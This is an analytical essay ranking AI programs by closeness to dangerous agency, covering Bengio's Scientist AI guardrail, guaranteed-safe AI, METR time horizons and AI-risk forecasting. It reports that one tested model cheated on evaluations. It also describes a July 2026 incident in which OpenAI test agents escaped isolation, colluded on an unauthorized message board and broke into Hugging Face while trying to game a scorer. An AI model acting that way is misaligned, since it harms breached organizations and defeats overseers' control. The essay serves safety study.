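LeCun's reply is that a text predictor is not the kind of model he says is missing. Unlike a joint-embedding model, which can leave out irrelevant details, Qwen-AgentWorld has to write out the whole screen. Some of what it writes is guesswork, so the Qwen Team had to instruct its scoring model to accept any plausible timestamp or process number. A written record also leaves out whatever the computer didn't display. The team found that simulated practice works poorly without a detailed description of the starting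 state, which supports LeCun on this point.

The reply is weaker as an argument about risk. Qwen-AgentWorld fits the definition of a world model LeCun gave in his conversation with Manyika. The Qwen Team compares its combined agent and world model to his 2022 design, though that design also has a separate cost module and an explicit search. LeCun accepts that language models do well at programming, and an agent can do harm through software even if it can't do physical tasks such as clearing a table.

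LeCun could still be right that long plans require prediction in an abstract space, even for software. If he is, the large laboratories could adopt the method, since his collaborators have published several versions of it, and would presumably connect it to the agents they already have.

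## World models meant to make AI safer

Some of the researchers most worried about dangerous agents want explicit world models as a protection against them. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, proposes a world model that would predict harm but never act. David Dalrymple, who directs a British research program, wants to use world models to prove that an AI system will stay within limits. If either plan works, progress on world models could lower the risk from AI, whereas the relocation claim implies that it would raise it.

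### A predictor without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI. Its world model generates theories that could explain the available data, each a set of statements about what causes what. A second component, the inference machine, uses these theories to assign probabilities to possible answers to a question. It could estimate an action's effects, as the cart's model does, and also the causes of past events.

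Bengio and colleagues describe agency as a combination of intelligence, the means to act, and goal-directedness, which is a preference for some outcomes over others. They argue that an AI system must have all three to escape human control in the ways they fear. Scientist AI is meant to be safe because it would have intelligence but no goals, and its only action would be to output probabilities.

Human text is a difficult source for such a system, because people lie, make mistakes and have goals of their own. A language model learns to write what a person would write. Scientist AI would instead record that somebody made a statement, and estimate separately whether it is true. It would treat a claim by the Flat Earth Society as evidence about the society, and could still give the claim itself a probability near zero.

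The system would also keep many theories at once. It would weight each one by

2^(−length of the theory in bits) × probability of the data if the theory is true.

Short theories that fit the data therefore count most, and every additional bit halves a theory's starting weight.

### How it would veto an action

Bengio and colleagues want to use Scientist AI as a guardrail that checks what other AI systems propose to do. Suppose an agent runs a city's water supply and proposes to raise the pressure in an old pipe to fill a reservoir faster. The sensors on the pipe have recently given strange readings. One theory is that a sensor is faulty, and another is that the pipe is cracked. The cracked-pipe theory takes two more bits to state, so it starts with a quarter of the weight of the faulty-sensor theory, but the readings are twice as likely if the pipe is cracked. The faulty-sensor theory therefore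 ends up with twice the weight of the cracked-pipe theory.

| Theory | Weight | Chance of a burst at high pressure | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sensor is faulty | 2/3 | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| The pipe is cracked | 1/3 | 30% | 10% |
| All theories | 1 | | 10.07% |

If the designers set the threshold at 1 percent, the guardrail blocks the action. A system that relied only on the more likely theory would have estimated the risk at 0.1 percent and approved the action.

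This averaging is the proposal's main defense against model exploitation. It makes the system less confident when theories disagree, but it can't help if no theory with much weight includes the crack.

The guardrail would treat the wording of a safety rule in a similar way. A ban on damaging property might or might not cover a flooded road. The guardrail would consider every plausible reading of the rule and estimate the probability that the action violates at least one of them.

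Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a more exact rule, which compares giving an answer with withholding it. The system withholds the answer if

log-odds of harm if it answers − log-odds of harm if it doesn't ≥ *α*,

where the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*) for a probability *p*, and the designers choose *α*. The same calculation can apply to an agent's actions. If *α* is 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, the rule blocks anything that at least doubles the odds of harm. Suppose the old pipe has a 1.1 percent chance of bursting at normal pressure. Raising the pressure multiplies the odds by about ten, so the guardrail still blocks it.

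The comparison keeps the guardrail from blocking an action because of a danger that would exist without it. But a rule based on odds becomes more permissive when the situation is already dangerous. With the same *α*, it blocks an action that raises the chance of harm from 1 to 3 percent and allows one that raises it from 30 to 40 percent.

Small risks can also add up. Ten actions that each multiply the odds of harm by 1.5 would all pass, but together they could raise the chance of harm from 1 to 37 percent. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit for the whole deployment, though they leave open how to divide it among individual decisions. They also assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. This may be false for a water supply, since an empty reservoir is dangerous if there is a fire.

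### Whether training would produce an honest predictor

A guardrail is useless if it conceals harm. If training rewarded a predictor for the effects of its answers, it might learn to steer events, for example by making the world more predictable so that its answers are more accurate. In the 2026 design, each training run uses a fixed set of data, and nothing that happens after the system gives an answer affects that run.

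Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if it would cause more risk than the designers' limit allows, even with the guardrail in place. They prove that

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

When untrained, randomly initialized predictors are grouped by their score on the training objective, *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million.

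The proof is short because most of the argument is in its assumptions. Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be small because serious harm would require the predictor to underestimate danger on many related questions. If 20 errors were independent and each equally likely to overestimate or underestimate danger, all 20 would underestimate it about once in a million times. But a neural network's errors are often related. The text-based world models that researchers have tested as action checkers were biased toward predicting success, and such a bias can lower many estimates of harm at once without any hidden goal. If training tends to produce this bias, *C* could be large. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly calculate either number in practice, and that experiments could refute a claim that *R* is small but couldn't confirm it.

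Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. LawZero started with about $30 million and more than a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. By January 2026 he was "very convinced" that people can build AI without hidden goals, according to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026). The 2026 paper lists requirements for a system rather than describing a finished one; for example, it gives no complete algorithm for separating facts from people's claims. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the main components at scale.

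### A short loop turns a predictor into an agent

Anyone with access to a good predictor could turn it into an agent with a small program that repeats four steps:

1. List some possible actions.
2. Ask the predictor how likely each one is to achieve the goal.
3. Carry out the action with the highest probability.
4. Include the result in the next question.

This is a planner like the cart's, with the predictor as its world model and the goal in place of the cost function. Scientist AI would keep no memory between questions, but the program can store whatever the agent needs to remember.

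Bengio and colleagues raised this problem themselves in 2025, describing a user who repeatedly asks what an agent would do to achieve a goal and has a program carry out the answers. Their main technical response is to have a second copy of Scientist AI check the questions and answers. That could stop a customer who reaches the predictor through LawZero's servers, but not somebody who has stolen the model and leaves out the check. Bengio and colleagues say technical measures aren't enough and also call for legislation and treaties. The 2026 safety guarantee covers neither misuse nor agents built around the predictor.

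A stronger reply is that the loop makes the goal visible, because the 2026 design calls for anything that resembles agency to be in separate code that people can audit. As with LeCun's guardrails, though, the goal may still be wrong even if people can read it.

A predictor might influence events even without a loop. Suppose a bank's customers trust its forecasts. If it gives a 5 percent chance that the bank will collapse, they leave their money where it is. If it gives 90 percent, they rush to withdraw their money. Either forecast would be correct once published, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one to give. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues suggested asking for the probability of a collapse if nobody saw the forecast. In the 2026 design, the surrounding code chooses between self-consistent forecasts by audited criteria, such as which one leads to less predicted harm.

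Bengio and colleagues don't rule out building agents this way on purpose. Their 2025 paper describes a Scientist AI that has been turned into an agent, but keeps its guardrails, as a good starting point for safer agents. They add that the world might one day need a safe superintelligent agent to defend itself against a dangerous one.

### Proofs about a world model

Scientist AI would estimate the risk of each action as it comes up. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and co-authors, sets out a more demanding approach with three components. A world model describes how the AI system's environment behaves. A safety specification states exactly what the system must or must not do. A verifier checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a proof, a bound on the probability of failure, or a comparable guarantee.

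If the worker is at mark 2, the specification could be that the cart must never reach him, however long it rolls after its two commands. The verifier checks all nine plans, and the result depends on the world model.

| World model | Plans that the verifier approves |
|---|---|
| Every push has exactly the expected strength | left–left, left–coast, left–right, coast–left, coast–coast, right–left |
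| A push can be up to 50 percent weaker or stronger | left–left, left–coast, coast–left, coast–coast |
| The same, with the spring bumper at mark −1 | coast–coast |

The second model is deliberately cautious. It rules out "left, right" because a weak push left followed by a strong push right could leave the cart rolling toward the worker. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends this kind of caution where feasible. The verifier approves fewer plans, but the guarantee holds even if the engineers don't know exactly how strong the motor is.

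However, the second model leaves out the bumper. Three of the four plans it allows would send the cart left into the bumper, which would bounce it back into the worker. The proof is correct, but only for a rail without a bumper.

Smaller errors can also add up over a long plan. Suppose the model's probabilities are off by at most 0.1 percentage points at each step. Over 100 steps, the true probability of failure could be up to 10 percentage points higher than the verifier calculated, so a calculated risk of 1 percent could mean a true risk of up to 11 percent.

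Even that guarantee requires knowing how large the model's errors are. According to *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), recent research shows that systems can learn world models with a measurable abstraction error, which is roughly the mismatch between a simplified model and the environment it represents. The paper proposes agents that improve such a model as they act, while checking whether they still meet their specifications. This is a plausible way to handle small, detectable errors, but an agent can't measure its model's error in a situation it has never encountered. The proposal also makes the verifiable world model part of an agent, whereas Bengio wants to keep the two separate.

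### Whether a broad enough model is possible

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a world model needs only enough detail for the specification and the setting. This works for a rule such as "keep the voltage on this power line within limits", but a rule such as "never cause a catastrophe" could require a reliable model of almost anything, including the computer networks, markets and people that a dangerous agent could act on.

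Bengio and colleagues are also optimistic because a description of how the world works can be much simpler than the calculations needed to answer questions about it. The rules of the board game Go fit on one page, but playing it well takes a large neural network. A system that had learned the rules could generate its own practice data. However, programmers already know the rules of Go, and nobody has a one-page set of rules for a hospital or an economy. Bengio and colleagues concede that methods based on world models have generally been less successful when the system has to learn the model. Researchers had also tested the group's preferred inference methods only on narrow theories, with networks much smaller than those of the leading AI systems.

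Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) committed £59 million to Dalrymple's approach through a program called Safeguarded AI. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* described the original plan. The program's first part would create a shared language and platform for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs. A second part would develop AI systems that could use these tools.

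In November 2025, ARIA canceled the main phase of the second part shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the leading AI models had improved faster than he expected, and that many of the abilities the program needed would probably arrive without its help. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* says that ARIA moved the £18 million intended for this work to the tools. It also says that timely international agreement on a "gatekeeper" procedure, which would have used such guarantees to control powerful AI, has become less likely. ARIA has therefore shifted its focus to making society more resilient.

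Much of the new work concerns software. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration is a firewall with a mathematical proof that it works, to protect infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. ARIA is also spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use. The projects' targets include software that contains AI agents and code on millions of Android devices.

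Dalrymple gives practical reasons for this change, including faster feedback and the need for results soon. The change also makes modeling easier, because a program follows written rules that a model can reproduce almost exactly. But the model will still leave things out. For example, a proof about a firewall doesn't cover the risk that an employee gives a password to a stranger.

The tools could also make language models more capable, so a program intended to restrain powerful AI could help build it. Dalrymple expects the large AI laboratories to train their models on ARIA's open-source tools and examples, which would improve the models' formal reasoning. He sees this as a benefit to both sides, because better models would make the tools more valuable.

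### The same predictions can prevent harm or cause it

A guardrail can block a plan to cause a blackout only if it can predict which actions would cause one, and an attacker would want the same prediction. Bengio says the guardrail must also be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World. If LawZero succeeds, it will therefore have built something close to the world model that premise 3 requires, one that is accurate across many domains.

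The relocation claim still requires premise 4. A world model predicts what will happen, but the danger also depends on what people attach to it. LawZero intends to attach a veto, but someone who stole the model could attach the four-step loop and make the world more dangerous.

LawZero's work also doesn't belong clearly to either the language-model or the world-model approach. In the short term, Bengio and colleagues plan to adapt an existing language model as a guardrail, and they plan to train a full Scientist AI from scratch only later. If the adapted model could predict harm reliably, that would be evidence against the objection that language models lack a world model.

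Keeping the predictor secure therefore matters as much as making it honest. LawZero could let other developers submit actions for approval without giving them the model. If LawZero published the model, anyone could use its predictions without the veto.

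## How far each program is from dangerous agency

None of the six cases combines broad prediction, a planner, a lasting goal and the means to do large-scale harm, but the missing elements differ between cases. The table applies the five questions to each case. LeCun's 2022 design and Scientist AI are proposals, not working systems, so their rows describe what their designers intend.

| Case | What does it predict? | How far ahead? | Does anything search over actions? | Who sets the goal? | What can it act on? |
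|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's 2022 design (proposal) | Latent states of the physical world | Not specified; the critic extends its reach | Yes, in Mode 2 | Designers fix the drives and the configurator weights them | Whatever body its builders give it |
| Joint-embedding planners | Latent states of a filmed or simulated scene | From a quarter of a second to one short episode | Yes | A person supplies a picture | One robot arm, or an agent in a simulation |
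| Google DeepMind's worlds and agents | Frames of a game or generated scene | Up to a few minutes | No, but reinforcement learning selects actions during training | A person, or Gemini during practice | Games and generated scenes |
| Start-ups | Atlas predicts views of a place; the others have disclosed little | Up to a minute of video for Atlas | Not in Atlas; AMI intends to build planners | Customers | Nothing for Atlas; games and perhaps robots for General Intuition |
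| Language-model agents with a text-based world model | What a computer will display next | One action at a time, for up to 50 steps | Only if a developer adds a search | A user types a request | Software and websites |
| Scientist AI (proposal) | Probabilities of answers, including the effects of actions | As far as the question requires | No, unless somebody adds a loop | It has no goal of its own | Nothing; it only outputs probabilities |

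### What the cases share and where they differ

All the working systems are narrow. Qwen-AgentWorld is the broadest, with seven kinds of software environment, but it predicts nothing outside a computer. The systems also get their goals from outside, as a picture, an instruction or a reward. SIMA 2 is a partial exception because Gemini can invent practice tasks for it, but the agent still doesn't invent them itself.

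The programs' horizons are far shorter than a human project. A person would need months to carry out a plan to take over a company, and a few minutes of video or 50 computer commands might cover one step of it.

The systems differ in whether they compare predicted outcomes before acting, and in whether a language model is part of them.

| | No language model | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Searches over predicted outcomes | Joint-embedding planners | Research prototypes such as WebDreamer |
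| Doesn't search over them | Dreamer 4's policy, General Intuition's action model | SIMA 2, most language-model agents |

The component reading of the objection implies that danger should come from the systems at the top left of this table. They plan most like the cart on its rail, but they can act on the fewest things. The systems on the right have most of the access to the wider world, since they read instructions, operate software and work for paying customers.

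Developers can turn a simulator into a planner fairly easily. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* argues that a single model can produce pictures, predicted states or proposed actions, depending on how developers query it. If so, a company with a good simulator wouldn't have to start over to build a planner.

### Time horizons of language-model agents

The objection concerns ordinary language-model agents, which have no separate world model. The best-known measure of what they can do comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then has an AI agent try the same tasks. It fits a curve, which in simplified form is

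probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time. Suppose *h* is 12 hours and *β* is 0.6. The agent would then succeed on 82 percent of one-hour tasks but only 18 percent of 144-hour tasks. Its 80 percent horizon would be about 1.2 hours.

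An agent that averages 50 percent success on tasks near its time horizon can still be very reliable at some of them. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon in that range always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's measurements for two models from 2026 show how uncertain the method has become.

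| Model | Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard method | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Counts as failure (standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is wide because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which made it hard to estimate an upper limit on its abilities. When METR added another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, in May, it warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

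GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, caused a different problem by exploiting flaws in the tests. METR (2026) detected more cheating by it than by any other public model tested in the same agent setup, and considers none of the three estimates robust. Cheating makes software skill harder to measure, but it is part of the evidence about dangerous agency, because an agent that gets around a tester's rules is pursuing a goal against resistance.

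METR published its next update on November 20. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that the new tests include much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models do worse when a task requires judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

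Critics think even the shorter horizons exaggerate what agents can do at work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out that METR's tasks have automatic scoring, involve no other agents and rarely penalize mistakes. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real research.

Evidence also suggests that the agents are useful in practice. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR studied Anthropic's research for 11 weeks and found that the company had made about two years' worth of progress in one year. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though human researchers still control the work.

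### Hours of software work and seconds of robot motion

Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours, and V-JEPA 2-AC looked a quarter of a second ahead in its timed test. The two numbers measure different things, so their ratio doesn't show how much closer one system is to dangerous agency than the other.

METR's number measures a task's difficulty by the time a person would need for it. It doesn't measure how far into the future the agent can predict, or how long the agent works, since agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The number for V-JEPA 2-AC is its planning horizon, which doesn't measure difficulty.

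Expressing both in human working time would not solve the problem. A person can pick up a cup in a couple of seconds, but that time doesn't measure how hard the task is for a robot. Zidan and colleagues relate this gap to Moravec's paradox, the observation that movement and perception are often harder for machines than chess or language. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covers domains including self-driving and computer use, though the data for many of them are less robust than its software data.

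The time-horizon scale is uneven even within software. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

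Risk also depends on what a system can do by succeeding. Someone who completes 12 hours of skilled hacking might expose a company's customer records, which would do more harm than a robot moving cups for the same amount of time.

### Unauthorized actions in July 2026

In July 2026, language-model agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what happened. OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises under reduced safeguards and meant to keep them isolated from the internet. They got around that isolation, compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and reached outside companies. Before the attack on Hugging Face, one agent had taken control of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform.

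METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigated the agents' behavior separately. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Some agents recognized that the attack was outside the scope of their task and took part anyway.

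The agents seem to have been trying to pass the test. Many of them had exercises that were impossible to solve as intended. They looked for a way to cheat and wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. The investigators concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. According to OpenAI, it didn't improve the agents' scores.

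OpenAI writes that such agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed". That is true of the attack, but people assigned the exercises that led to it. The agents worked out the means themselves. Some stopped working on their own exercises and gathered access and information that might help the group, which is a small-scale example of instrumental convergence.

The agents partly fit the definition of dangerous agency. They pursued a goal for days, over many steps and on several organizations' systems, and they overcame some resistance. After OpenAI erased an earlier message board while repairing an outage, the agents set up another within days. But OpenAI's security team didn't yet understand what it was dealing with, so the agents weren't facing an alert opponent. They obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face, and OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers'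 data. The incident was serious, but the harm was far from large-scale, and every domain involved was software.

### What the incident means for the objection

The Hugging Face break-in counts strongly against the component reading, at least as a claim about goal-directed harm. OpenAI identifies four patterns that contributed to the agents' behavior: cheating for reward, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorized communication, and adopting goals from one another. None of these requires a separate world model or a planner that queries one, so it is hard to argue that an agent needs such a component to choose a target and break in.

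LeCun could reply that the agents behaved as he would expect from systems that predict badly, because they spent days on an attack that gained them nothing. That is a fair description of their error, but an agent with a false belief about its reward can still model computers accurately enough to do damage.

It is harder to tell whether the agents had implicit world models. They may have predicted what their commands would do, but software also allows trial and error. When many agents share discoveries, even poor guesses can be enough. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of working and attempts are independent, 700 attempts have a 99.9 percent chance of at least one success. The theorem by Richens and colleagues doesn't settle the question, because it requires competence across a wide range of goals, and nobody has shown that these agents have it.

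Researchers could investigate this directly by collecting the agents' predictions before each action, comparing them with the results, and repeating the test on unfamiliar systems where trial and error isn't possible. Outsiders would need more access than they have had. After the incident, The Decoder reported that METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved and reproduce the behavior in similar situations.

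The objection could still be right about much more capable agents. Trial and error works badly when one failed attempt alerts the defenders or destroys the equipment. An agent that had to outmaneuver governments for months, or run factories, would have fewer chances to fail safely and would need better predictions. LeCun may be right that language models can't supply them. Someone who makes this narrower objection concedes that language-model agents can do deliberate harm and denies only that they can do it on the largest scale.

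### The ranking

Ordinary language-model agents are closer to dangerous agency than any of the explicit world-model programs. They have already taken harmful actions on real organizations' systems without anyone ordering them to. They lack reliability over projects lasting weeks, good judgment where no automatic check exists, and a demonstrated ability to defeat defenders who know about them. In June, METR judged that current models' limited capabilities reduced the risk of a catastrophic loss of control more than their alignment did.

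The six cases rank as follows, from closest to furthest.

| Place | Program | Main missing piece | Confidence in the placing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Language-model agents with a text-based world model | Predictions that are reliable enough for long plans, especially when something goes wrong | High |
| 2 | Google DeepMind's worlds and agents | Long memory, and skills that work outside games | Moderate |
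| 3 | Start-ups | A general agent that outsiders can test | Low |
| 4 | Joint-embedding planners | Abstract goals, and accurate prediction in unfamiliar surroundings | Moderate |
| 5 | Scientist AI (proposal) | A working predictor, then somebody to attach a goal and the means to act | Low |
| 6 | LeCun's 2022 design (proposal) | A way to train the configurator, and a world model that covers people and institutions | Low |

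The program that combines a leading agent with a world model ranks first because leading agents can already operate software. This ranking does not apply to the specific models that Alibaba and Meta released, which are less capable than the agents in the July incident. Adding a world model may not help much, but a developer could leave it out if it made the agent worse.

DeepMind comes second because SIMA 2 already joins a language model to a general screen-and-keyboard interface and can practice without new human demonstrations. DeepMind would have to extend SIMA 2's skills from games to other software, whereas the joint-embedding planners would need a much broader world model and a new way to state goals.

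The third-place ranking is mostly a guess. World Labs on its own would rank near the bottom, since Atlas has no goals and takes no actions. General Intuition might belong above DeepMind if its agents work in the real world as well as its chief executive suggests. AMI overlaps with the fourth-place program because AMI's researchers are developing that program's planners, and AMI may have made progress it hasn't published.

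The proposals are furthest from dangerous agency because most of what they need doesn't exist. Scientist AI is closer than LeCun's design because LawZero plans to start by adapting an existing language model, and a short loop of code is enough to turn a good predictor into an agent. This ranking doesn't account for how dangerous the finished systems would be. LeCun's design would have standing drives of its own, while Scientist AI would have them only if somebody added them.

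Secrecy makes the whole ranking less certain, but it affects the large laboratories too. The model mainly responsible for the July attack was internal to OpenAI, and METR's study of Anthropic, which Newsroom America describes as heavily redacted, covered several unreleased models. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident spent only six days at OpenAI, had to analyze the transcripts with AI agents that were often unreliable, and let OpenAI redact non-public information. They say that, except where noted, the redactions hid nothing important to their conclusions.

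A start-up would need very large undisclosed advances to overtake language-model agents, whose abilities are already public. A single product could change the order among the start-ups, DeepMind and the joint-embedding planners. For example, if AMI showed a planner completing hour-long tasks in software it had never encountered, AMI would rank at least second.

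## How forecasts of AI risk should change

The ranking compares programs as they stood in late 2026, but a forecast also has to cover systems that nobody has built yet. One way to bring the missing-world-model objection into a forecast is to estimate the risk twice, once on the assumption that the objection is wrong and once on the assumption that it is right, and then take a weighted average:

total risk = (1 − *q*) × risk if the objection is wrong + *q* × risk if it is right,

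where *q* is the probability that the objection is right. "Risk" here means the chance that any AI system achieves dangerous agency within ten years. The chance of a catastrophe is lower, since a system with the capacity to do large-scale harm might never do any.

### A worked example

All the inputs in this example are illustrative. Suppose a forecaster gives the objection a 40 percent chance of being right. If it is wrong, she puts the risk at 30 percent, from all kinds of AI system together. If it is right, she assumes there is no risk. Her total is

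0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 0% = 18%.

The zero is a mistake because the objection rules out only language models. Somebody might still develop a different basic approach to building AI that doesn't have their limitations. Suppose there is a 53 percent chance of this within ten years, and a 30 percent chance that the new approach, if developed, produces dangerous agency in the same period. The risk if the objection is right becomes 53% × 30%, or about 16 percent, which raises the total risk to about 24 percent.

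The forecaster should also take account of the incidents of 2026, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. Suppose she starts with a 40 percent belief that the objection is right. Then out of 100 possible worlds, it is right in 40 and wrong in 60. Suppose also that incidents like these happen in 10 percent of the worlds where it is right and 40 percent of the worlds where it is wrong, which makes 4 worlds and 24 worlds. The incidents did happen, so only those 28 worlds remain, and the objection is right in 4 of them. Her belief in it should fall to about 14 percent.

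| Step | Belief in the objection | Risk if it is wrong | Risk if it is right | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no successor to language models | 40% | 30% | 0% | 18% |
| Allow for a successor | 40% | 30% | 16% | 24% |
| Take account of the incidents | 14% | 30% | 16% | 28% |

A forecaster who ignored the objection would have put the total at 30 percent. Once she allows for a successor and the incidents, the objection lowers her estimate by only about two points.

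How much the incidents should change the forecast depends on how much more likely they were if the objection is wrong than if it is right, and people will dispute that ratio. Forlini (2026) reported LeCun's view in October 2026, after the incidents, in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. LeCun could argue that systems that can't foresee the results of their actions were always likely to cause accidents. If the incidents were 40 percent likely with the objection wrong and 30 percent likely with it right, belief in the objection falls only to 33 percent, and the total is about 25 percent. But the break-in lasted for days and involved hundreds of agents, which would be unusual for an accident, so a ratio well above one seems reasonable.

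### Which inputs matter most

The next table starts from the final total of 28 percent and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Value in the example | Values tried | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk if the objection is wrong | 30% | 10% to 60% | 11% to 54% |
| Initial belief in the objection | 40% | 90% to 10% | 20% to 30% |
| Chance that a new paradigm proves dangerous | 30% | 10% to 90% | 26% to 32% |
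| How many times likelier the incidents are if the objection is wrong | 4 | 1 to 10 | 24% to 29% |
| Chance of a new paradigm within ten years | 53% | 20% to 80% | 27% to 29% |

The forecast depends far more on the risk from language models if the objection is wrong than on anything else. This is partly because the incidents have already lowered the probability that the objection is right to 14 percent, so the case where it is right gets little weight.

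The order changes for a confident skeptic. Someone who is 90 percent sure of the objection and thinks the incidents are no evidence either way would put the total risk at 3 percent if he assumed that no successor could be dangerous. If he used the example's 16 percent for the successor instead, his total would be 17 percent, with more than four fifths of it coming from the successor. Skeptics therefore have more reason than anyone else to think carefully about what might replace language models.

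Believing the objection can raise a forecaster's total risk estimate if the risk is higher when the objection is right than when it is wrong. Suppose the risk is 30 percent if the objection is wrong, and there is a 53 percent chance of a new paradigm if it is right. The risk is then the same in both cases when a new paradigm has a 57 percent chance of proving dangerous. A forecaster who puts that chance at 90 percent, perhaps because a successor might be harder to align, should worry more if language models are a dead end. If he is also 90 percent sure of the objection, his total estimate is 46 percent.

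### Where the 53 percent comes from

The figure follows from an argument in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 Astral Codex Ten post by the blogger Scott Alexander. He argues that even if AGI needs a new paradigm, it isn't necessarily too far away to worry about, as some people claim, because new paradigms in AI have not been that rare.

Alexander asks how long the field will have to wait for an advance as important as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Researchers introduced it in 2017, nine years before his post. He applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted a given time will probably last about that long again, which suggests a wait of another nine years.

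The rule has a simple derivation. Suppose the last advance came *a* years ago, and the present is equally likely to fall at any point in the wait between that advance and the next one. The next advance will come within *t* years if the fraction of the wait that has already passed is at least *a*/(*a* + *t*). The probability of this is

1 − *a*/(*a* + *t*) = *t*/(*a* + *t*).

With *a* = 9 and *t* = 10, the result is 10/19, or 53 percent. The chance reaches 25 percent after three years, the figure Alexander gives. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, he gets a 25 percent chance within about five years. He notes that people who expect language models alone to reach AGI often give similar dates.

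### How well the rule holds up

The answer depends on which advance is taken as the starting point. The table uses the dates in Alexander's list and the 40 percent probability the forecaster gave the objection before the incidents.

| Last comparable advance | Years since | Chance of another within ten years | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer networks (1967) | 59 | 14% | 20% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 38% | 23% |
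| Transformers (2017) | 9 | 53% | 24% |
| Chatbots trained on human ratings (2022) | 4 | 71% | 27% |
| Models that reason step by step (2024) | 2 | 83% | 28% |

The choice of date should depend on what the skeptic thinks is missing. According to Alexander, LeCun thinks the first AGI may still use deep learning, while Marcus thinks it will combine deep learning with something else. The 2017 date therefore fits LeCun's view reasonably well, but Marcus's view might require an earlier one. The recent dates fit neither view, because another advance the size of step-by-step reasoning would probably not resolve their objections.

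The rule also uses no information about AI, so it would give the same answer for any field whose last big advance came nine years ago. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten wanted to see AI forecasts compared with the many failed predictions that a technology would arrive by a certain year, along with an argument for why this case is different. The rule can't supply that argument. Alexander's list also includes only advances that worked, so it can't be used to estimate how often a promising field stops advancing.

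The 53 percent is better seen as one reasonable guess than as a measurement, because a different method gives a lower figure. If deep learning and the transformer are the only two advances of the right size since 1967, and such advances arrive at a constant average rate, the chance of another within ten years is 29 percent. With the rest of the example unchanged, the total before the incidents would be 21 percent.

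None of the advances on Alexander's list produced AGI, and the next paradigm may also not be enough. Suppose AGI needs two more advances, and advances arrive at the constant rate that gives a 53 percent chance of at least one in ten years. The chance of at least two in that time is only 17 percent. In the worked example, the 30 percent chance that a new paradigm proves dangerous has to account for the possible need for further advances, as well as the time developers need to turn an idea into a working system.

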